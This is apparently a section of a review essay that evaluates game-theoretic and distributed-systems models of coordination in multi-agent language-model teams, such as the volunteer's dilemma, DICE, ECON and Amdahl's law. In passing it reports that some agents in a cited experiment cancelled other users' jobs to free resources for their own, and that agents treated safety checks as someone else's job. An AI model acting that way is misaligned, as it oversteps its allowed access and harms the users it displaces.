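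With n agents there are n pure equilibria, each with exactly one reviewer. The reviewer gets 0.7, which is less than the others get but better than the 0 it would get by stopping. To find the mixed equilibrium, let q be the probability that an agent does not review. An agent that reviews gets 0.7 for certain. One that doesn't gets 1 if any of the others reviews, which happens with probability 1 − qⁿ⁻¹. The two choices are equally good when

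qⁿ⁻¹ = 0.3,

and the code goes unreviewed with probability qⁿ.

| Agents | Chance that a given agent reviews | Chance that nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 9% |
| 3 | 45% | 16% |
| 5 | 26% | 22% |
| 10 | 13% | 26% |

Adding agents makes a review less likely, because each relies more on the others to do it. The average payoff stays at 0.7 however large the group is, so the agents do no better than if they all reviewed every time.

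Selfishness causes most of this neglect. If five agents had to use the same probability but cared about the group's total, they would choose q so that q⁴ = 0.3/5. Each would then review about half the time, and the code would go unreviewed only 3% of the time instead of 22%. Coordination failure alone causes the remaining 3%, as well as the wasted effort when several agents review at once. Naming one reviewer solves both problems and raises the average payoff from 0.82 to 0.94.

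Even selfish agents would keep to such an assigned role, if the reviewer expects nobody else to step in. Naming a second reviewer as a precaution can backfire. If one review is enough and neither agent knows who should go first, they face the dilemma again, and the code goes unreviewed 9% of the time. If the effort of reviewing exceeded 1, assigning the role would not be enough, because an agent would always gain by skipping the review. The designer would then have to reward the reviewer or enforce the role.

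People volunteer more often than the mixed equilibrium predicts. In Diekmann's 1993 experiment, where the cost of volunteering was half the benefit, 39% of students in pairs declined to volunteer, against a predicted 50%. In groups of five, 72% declined, against a predicted 84%. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) notes that individuals in experiments do volunteer less in larger groups, but that experiments typically don't find the predicted fall in the chance that at least one person volunteers.

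Unequal costs helped pairs of students coordinate. When volunteering cost one student 20 points and the other 80, only 16% of those with the low cost declined, compared with 93% of those with the high cost. The mixed equilibrium predicts the reverse, with 80% of the low-cost students and 20% of the high-cost students declining. The students seem to have treated the one with the lower cost as the obvious volunteer, as Schelling's theory suggests. The effect disappeared in groups of five, where the member with the lowest cost declined 70% of the time, but the difference in costs was also much smaller there, at 40 points against 50. A designer who wants agents to decide among themselves who reviews could still try giving one of them a clear advantage, such as the only tool for running tests.

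### Do the assumptions fit language models?

#### Payoffs

A team model can assign payoffs to language-model agents without assuming that they want anything. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) explains that the payoff in such a model can belong to the head of the organisation. The model applies if the employees share the head's preferences or behave as if they did. In ChatDev, the payoff can therefore be the user's interest in a working program.

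This reply works less well for the volunteer's dilemma, which requires the volunteer to bear a private cost. ChatDev's reviewer doesn't bear one, because whoever runs the system pays for all the tokens. The dilemma fits better when agents serve different users and each has its own budget. Jones found that agents in teams tended to treat safety as someone else's job. This looks like the same reluctance to volunteer, but the agents could have learned it from text about human workplaces. Researchers could test this by making checks more expensive for one agent and measuring whether it checks less often.

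#### Best responses

An equilibrium predicts behaviour well only if agents tend to choose what is best for them given what the others do, and language models often don't. Their choices in the prisoner's dilemma changed when researchers renamed the actions, even though the payoffs stayed the same. They can also be poor at predicting one another. In the ball-collecting task, Yuan and colleagues asked agents to predict their partner's choice before making their own. The predictions were more than 90% accurate when both agents had to pick the same ball but only about 30% accurate when they had to pick different ones, which is when a prediction would have been most useful.

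However, the main negative result, the limit of n!/nⁿ, applies to any agents that choose independently from the same probabilities, even if they reason badly. Agents can also play a best response without calculating it. A designer who keeps only the prompts that work, or a training program that rewards the team's score, can select an equilibrium for them. This is roughly how Mao and Perrault's agents came to divide cleaning and eating in Cleanup.

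#### Copies as separate players

If all the players are copies of one model, it is strange to suppose that one might change its choice alone, because the reasoning that leads one copy to switch may lead the others to switch too. Some theorists use the term superrationality for choosing on the assumption that everyone who reasons alike will choose alike. In the volunteer's dilemma, superrational agents would adopt the strategy that leaves code unreviewed only 3% of the time. Diekmann considered superrationality a possible way out but noted that the resulting strategy is not an equilibrium. If the other four agents each review half the time, at least one of them will review with probability 0.94, so an agent that could change its choice alone would get 0.94 by declining and only 0.7 by reviewing.

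In the game of two jobs, the result is the same whether the copies are treated as superrational or as separate players. If both copies must write with the same probability p, they take different jobs with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. Superrational copies therefore still choose the same job half the time. Treating the copies as separate players is also reasonable in practice, since they have separate histories and pick their words independently.

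Being alike helps copies of a model divide roles once they have labels. A single strategy can then include the instruction "write if you are agent 1 and review if you are agent 2", and the copies are likely to interpret it the same way. Yuan and colleagues used this by prompting each agent to judge whether a target needs both agents at once, should go to one of them, or has stages to do in turn, and then to take the part that matches its label. Pairs given this prompt finished 99.6% of their tasks, compared with 71.1% for pairs that tried to predict each other. Yuan and colleagues describe the agents as deriving the division from the scene. But the prompt also included an instruction to apply the rule for each kind of target in a standard order, so the designers supplied part of the convention.

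## Formal models of stable coordination and how they fare

Game theory can list the ways agents might divide a task and the devices that would let them settle on one, but it is less clear whether it can explain when a stable division arises among real language-model agents. Guo, Wu and Yiu write in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) that systems such as CAMEL, ChatDev, MetaGPT and AutoGen "lack game-theoretic foundations for understanding when and why stable coordination emerges". In a January 2026 survey, Hao and colleagues also find the research fragmented and without a unifying theory. They see gaps in reaching good equilibria, designing communication so that agents gain by being honest, and modelling what agents know when each sees only part of the situation.

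Guo and colleagues' own model of coalition formation, ECON and DICE are game-theoretic models that each try to fill part of this gap. None of them yet explains the cooperation reported in the frameworks, although DICE may help developers build better teams. Another account draws on the study of computer networks and gives the agents no payoffs.

### What an explanation has to do

An explanation of stable coordination has to specify the agents' payoffs and information in advance, because anyone who can choose the payoffs afterwards can call almost any pattern an equilibrium. It also has to predict which pattern will appear and what would break it, and pass a test on data not used to set its parameters. Yao and colleagues' model of fairness did not meet the last condition, because they fitted its weights to the same games they wanted to explain.

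One result about dividing roles comes close to meeting all three conditions. If five identical agents choose independently among five jobs, they cover every job at most 3.8% of the time. If a team did much better, one of these assumptions would be wrong, most likely that the agents are identical. But the result explains only why teams fail in a very simple setting. It doesn't predict which division of labour a team will adopt once the agents have some way to agree.

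A design method only has to produce better teams, and it may do so for reasons that have little to do with the theory behind it.

### ECON and the equilibrium of beliefs

Agents often have to act without knowing what their partners know. Suppose two agents each search half of a company's files and can't compare notes. Whether the first should follow up a doubtful lead depends on what the second has probably found. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each agent has a rule for what to do given anything it might observe, and no agent can raise its expected payoff by changing its own rule alone:

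Uᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*) for every agent i and every rule πᵢ.

Here πᵢ* is agent i's rule in equilibrium, π₋ᵢ* stands for the other agents' rules, and Uᵢ is agent i's expected payoff.

ECON, published in 2025 as *From Debate to Equilibrium*, is designed to bring agents to such an equilibrium. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several of the same authors, describes ECON as a coordinator with a set of executors. The executors act on beliefs about one another instead of debating, and their underlying models stay unchanged. The ECON team tested it on six reasoning and planning benchmarks.

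Xie and colleagues prove that a Bayesian Nash equilibrium exists in a broad class of agent teams. The proof assumes that the possible states, actions and observations are finite, that rewards are bounded, and that agents remember everything they have seen and done. The last assumption is doubtful for agents that have to summarise long histories.

Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't predict what the agents will do. In the game where two agents succeed only if one writes a program and the other reviews it, neither has private information, so the Bayesian Nash equilibria are the ordinary Nash equilibria. In two of them the agents always take different roles, and in the third each picks a role at random and they fail half the time. The theorem holds whichever equilibrium they reach. Xie and colleagues raise the same objection to ECON and designed DICE to overcome it. ECON may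 still be a useful training target, because agents that learn from rewards can find a good equilibrium without a theory that predicts it.

### DICE and the choice among equilibria

Xie and colleagues argue that agent teams are often unstable because nothing in the system selects one of several workable conventions. For example, one agent may start dividing up the problem while another prepares for a debate. Either approach could work, but only if both agents adopt it.

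In their formal model, agents act simultaneously at each step. Part of the outcome goes into a public record, and each agent makes private observations. Rewards depend on the situation and the public record, and later rewards count for less. Most experiments use one coordinator and three executors, with rewards taken from the benchmark, such as 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one.

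DICE adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an agent's choices are. An agent that maximises its payoff plus this bonus chooses action a with probability

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/α),

where Q(a) is the payoff it expects from a, and the temperature α sets the size of the bonus. This rule is called a logit response. At a temperature near 0 the agent almost always takes the best action, and at a high temperature it chooses almost at random. The temperature here applies to expected payoffs, whereas a language model's own temperature setting applies to its scores for the next word.

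Agents are in a logit equilibrium when each agent's choices are logit responses to the others' choices. This is a form of the quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995 to describe players who make mistakes, but are less likely to make a mistake the more it would lower their payoff. DICE lets the temperature vary between agents and situations.

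The main theorem is that exactly one such equilibrium exists if the lowest temperature exceeds the coupling, L_c, which measures how strongly a change in one agent's behaviour can affect what is best for the others. Under further smoothness assumptions, a suitable learning procedure then reduces the distance to the equilibrium by at least a fixed proportion at each step.

#### A check with two jobs

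A single equilibrium is only useful if it is a good one. In the game of writing and reviewing, let q be the probability that agent 2 writes. Agent 1 expects a payoff of 1 − q from writing and q from reviewing, so its logit response is to write with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp((2q − 1)/α)).

Agent 2's response has the same form with p and q exchanged. Both equations always hold when each agent chooses each job half the time. Near that point, a small change in q moves p 1/(2α) times as far in the opposite direction. If α is below 1/2, the response is larger than the change, and a small difference between the agents can grow into a division of labour. If α is 1/2 or more, differences die out and only the fifty-fifty equilibrium remains.

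| Temperature | Number of equilibria | Chance of different jobs in the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 99.99% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 95.8% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 75.2% |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 50% |

The coupling in this game is also 1/2. DICE's condition for a single equilibrium therefore holds only when the agents clash half the time. Xie and colleagues describe a game with zero coupling as fully cooperative, but these two agents have identical interests and their coupling is well above zero.

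The entropy bonus doesn't favour either of the two perfect splits, because they are mirror images and the bonus applies equally to both agents. Giving the agents different temperatures doesn't help, since choosing each job half the time remains an equilibrium at any pair of temperatures. The agents need a label, a signal or a history that tells them apart.

#### How DICE avoids this outcome

Xie and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a game that rewards two agents for making the same choice. Each gets 1 if both choose L, 0.7 if both choose R, and nothing if they differ. The equilibrium in which both usually choose R disappears once the temperature exceeds about 0.261. In the equilibrium that remains, each agent chooses L about 97.5% of the time at that temperature. The entropy term works well here because one convention is better for both agents and they don't have to behave differently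 from each other.

DICE's teams also have ways to break ties without the entropy term. In each round the coordinator sends the executors a message of up to 70 tokens, which can serve as a shared signal. The executors also have separate histories, so they need not respond alike. In a text version of the card game Hanabi, removing the coordinator lowered the score by 18.7% and removing the entropy term lowered it by 23.5%, so both contribute to performance.

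Many of the benchmarks also don't require agents to divide the work. On a mathematics problem, each executor proposes a complete answer and the coordinator picks one. In the version of DICE that leaves the language models unchanged, an executor's "action" is a choice of settings, such as how randomly to pick words and whether to use tools. The theory is motivated by the conflict between dividing a problem and debating it, but the equilibrium concerns these settings.

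#### What the tests support

Xie and colleagues checked the uniqueness condition directly only in Hanabi, because estimating the coupling in larger tasks would take too much computation. They report that the lowest temperature exceeded the estimated coupling by 0.074. This is hard to reconcile with their default temperatures of 0.01 and 0.1, which they say the Hanabi experiment also used. With a lowest temperature of 0.01, the difference could not exceed 0.01 unless the coupling were negative. When they cut the temperatures to a quarter of their defaults, the reported difference was 0.032, which is larger than even the higher temperature of 0.025.

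They also prove that the team's total regret stays bounded however long it learns. Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with a reference strategy, which here is DICE's own equilibrium. Two agents that clashed half the time forever could therefore have no regret, if that was the selected equilibrium.

The benchmark results are better evidence for DICE as a design method. The table gives average scores on six reasoning and planning benchmarks with small Qwen models.

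| System | One attempt | Several attempts, best one selected |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 76.4% | 77.9% |
| Three agents with fixed settings | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| DICE | 79.8% | 81.2% |

The single model in the second column used about as many tokens as the team. Learning the settings added 1.3 points with one attempt and 1.8 points with several. These gains are more informative than Xie and colleagues' headline gain of 4.3 points over other prompting methods, which also includes the benefit of making several attempts. The gain from learning is modest, and it doesn't show that the agents had previously been switching between conventions, since better settings could have helped each agent separately.

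### Which agents choose to work together

Guo and colleagues examine how agents form groups. They use a hedonic game, in which each player cares only about who is in its own group. The players are six agents, two each running GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, with scores for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. If m, f and l are the best scores among a group's k members, the group's value is

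v = (m + f + l)/3 − 0.15 × k^1.3.

The last term is the cost of coordination, and members share the value equally. A grouping is Nash-stable if no agent would prefer to join another group or work alone.

Guo and colleagues' first theorem guarantees a stable grouping if agents can tell which of two groups is worth more to them and the group values meet certain conditions. The agents' margin of error has to be less than about 0.04, which is half the smallest difference in value. Guo and colleagues estimated margins of 0.14 to 0.22 for the three models, and they acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't apply to these models.

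Their second theorem gives a minimum probability of stability. It multiplies the probability that agents answer consistently by the probability that consistent agents reach a stable grouping. This gives a minimum of 35% for agents that followed a five-step prompt about skills, value and coordination costs. The observed rate with this prompt was about twice as high, and the other methods produced fewer stable groupings:

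| Method | Stable groupings |
|---|---|
| Five-step prompt | 73.2% |
| General step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% |
| Direct question | 41.8% |
| Random grouping | 28.3% |

Guo and colleagues estimated the inputs to the 35% minimum in the same experiments, so it is not an independent prediction. One input, 0.90, is the share of consistent runs that ended in a stable grouping. The theorem alone guarantees a share of only 0.38, which would lower the minimum to about 15%, below the rate for random groupings.

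A more serious problem is that, under the payoff formula, the only Nash-stable grouping is the one in which every agent works alone. Each of the six agents gets at least 0.51 alone, while each member of a pair gets less than 0.20, each member of a group of three gets less than 0.05, and larger groups have negative value. Yet in a run that Guo and colleagues present as stable, a GPT-4 agent working alone joined two others, which would have reduced its payoff from 0.57 to about 0.04.

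The reported rates can be so high because Guo and colleagues measured stability by asking the agents whether they would rather be in another group. Only one of the 203 possible groupings of six agents has every agent working alone, so 28.3% of random groupings could hardly have been stable in terms of payoffs. The five-step prompt made the agents' stated preferences more consistent, but this does not show that their groups were equilibria of the model.

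The prompt may still be useful. Accuracy on the groups' questions was 81% with it, 75% with general step-by-step reasoning and 72% with a direct question, though the language models tested date from 2024. The formal model would explain little about ChatDev or MetaGPT even with corrected payoffs, because designers chose the members of those teams and the theory doesn't cover who does which job within a group.

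### Teams as distributed systems

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) likens agent teams to distributed systems, which are sets of computers that do a job together by exchanging messages. In both, the members work at the same time, see only part of the situation and sometimes fail. Distributed systems theory predicts a team's speed and errors from the structure of the task and how its members share the work, without assigning any member a payoff.

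Its best-known formula is Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job can run in parallel and s agents work on it, the job goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If half the job can run in parallel, for example, the speedup never reaches 2, no matter how many agents join.

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the law on programming jobs with 20 subtasks each. Teams had one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

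| Job | Structure | p | Amdahl's limit with five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 18 subtasks independent of one another | 0.9 | 3.57 |
| Mixed | 10 independent subtasks and a chain of 10 | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| Highly serial | 16 subtasks that depend on one another | 0.2 | 1.19 |

They set p from the structure of each job rather than fitting it to the results, so this is a fairer test than those of the game-theoretic models. When they assigned the subtasks in advance, the parallel jobs sped up most and the serial jobs least, as the law predicts. Teams still fell well short of the limit on the parallel jobs, although the shortfall was not significant for teams using Claude.

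However, the formula does not give a true limit for these jobs, because Amdahl's law assumes that nothing else can happen while the serial part is running. In the mixed job, one agent can work through the chain while another does the ten independent subtasks. If all subtasks take equally long, two agents finish in half the time that one agent needs, a speedup of 2, whereas the formula allows only 1.33. The experiment therefore supports the order of the three predictions better than the exact limits.

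#### The cost of letting agents choose

Mieczkowski and colleagues then let agents choose their own subtasks and talk to one another as they worked. The results bear directly on the value of roles that nobody assigns:

| Median result | Subtasks assigned | Agents choose |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

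A speedup below 1 means the team was slower than one agent. Agents edited the same file at once, replaced one another's finished work and started subtasks before the ones they depended on were ready. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds without finishing anything. Their one advantage was that faster agents could take over work from slower ones.

The comparison favours assigning roles because the researchers knew in advance which subtasks depended on which. The designer of an ordinary software project may discover these dependencies only as the work proceeds, so roles assigned at the start could be a poor fit. When the dependencies are known, though, the result is a good reason to assign roles rather than wait for them to emerge.

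Amdahl's law can't explain why these teams were slower than a single agent, since it never predicts a speedup below 1. A fuller account would include the time lost to conflicts and messages. Mieczkowski and colleagues mention a formula that does this, Gunther's Universal Scalability Law, but leave testing it to future work.

#### Does a shared goal make payoffs unnecessary?

If all agents serve one goal, giving each agent its own payoff does little to explain these failures. Two agents with the same goal can still overwrite the same file, which is the same problem as both choosing to write and leaving nobody to review. Distributed computing and game theory also offer similar solutions, such as a coordinator or a fixed rule for who goes first.

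A formal model still requires something like a payoff for the team as a whole, to weigh speed against other factors such as token use. On the serial jobs with assigned subtasks, teams used 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent for an average speedup of 1.13 times. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of time and the price of tokens.

Individual payoffs matter again when agents act for different people. A rule for sharing a queue works only if agents follow it, but in the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues some agents cancelled other users' jobs to make room for their own. The distributed-computing account can describe the resulting conflict but can't predict which agents will break the rule. The account fits ChatDev and MetaGPT, whose agents work on one program, much better than it fits sellers that agree on prices.

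### Comparing the models with the frameworks

Xie and colleagues write that coupling formally explains the finding that teams often fail to beat a single agent. That finding comes from a comparison on six benchmarks, which Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) have since published as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. But nobody has measured the coupling on those benchmarks, so it can't yet explain why teams did well on financial analysis and badly on crafting in Minecraft. Xie and colleagues also expect DICE to help most when the coupling is high relative to the temperature, but their guarantee of a single equilibrium doesn't hold in those cases.

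The distributed-computing account fits the same results better, since agents can do financial research in parallel but have to craft items step by step. The match is only approximate, because Amdahl's law concerns speed and Kim and colleagues measured success. Mieczkowski and colleagues also knew of these results when they made their predictions, so the match is not an independent test.

Some failures in the frameworks fall outside all of these accounts. MetaGPT's engineer often ignored the architect's file structure even though it had received the current document, whereas computers in a distributed system typically conflict because one of them is working from an outdated copy. CAMEL's agents tended to swap roles after a confused message. DICE might describe this as a drift between conventions, but it doesn't predict how often such a drift should happen or which message should set it off.

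A theory of which convention agents adopt would also have to account for group size. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied how the number of agents changes their collective decisions. According to a summary by their research group, NERDS, groups built from the same model and doing the same task can reach opposite outcomes solely because their sizes differ. A theorem that an equilibrium exists doesn't predict such a reversal.

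The logit equilibrium makes at least one testable prediction about agents that divide roles. Differences between the agents should grow into stable roles only when the payoff for a successful split is more than twice their temperature. Researchers could estimate an agent's temperature from choices it makes alone between options with known payoffs, then have pairs of agents play the game of writing and reviewing over many rounds with different payoffs for a successful split. With a temperature of 0.4, pairs should keep clashing about half the time at a payoff of 0.7 but start to specialise at a payoff of 1. The prediction could well fail. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that renaming the actions in a game changed models' choices even though the payoffs stayed the same, so a temperature estimated in one game might not apply in another.
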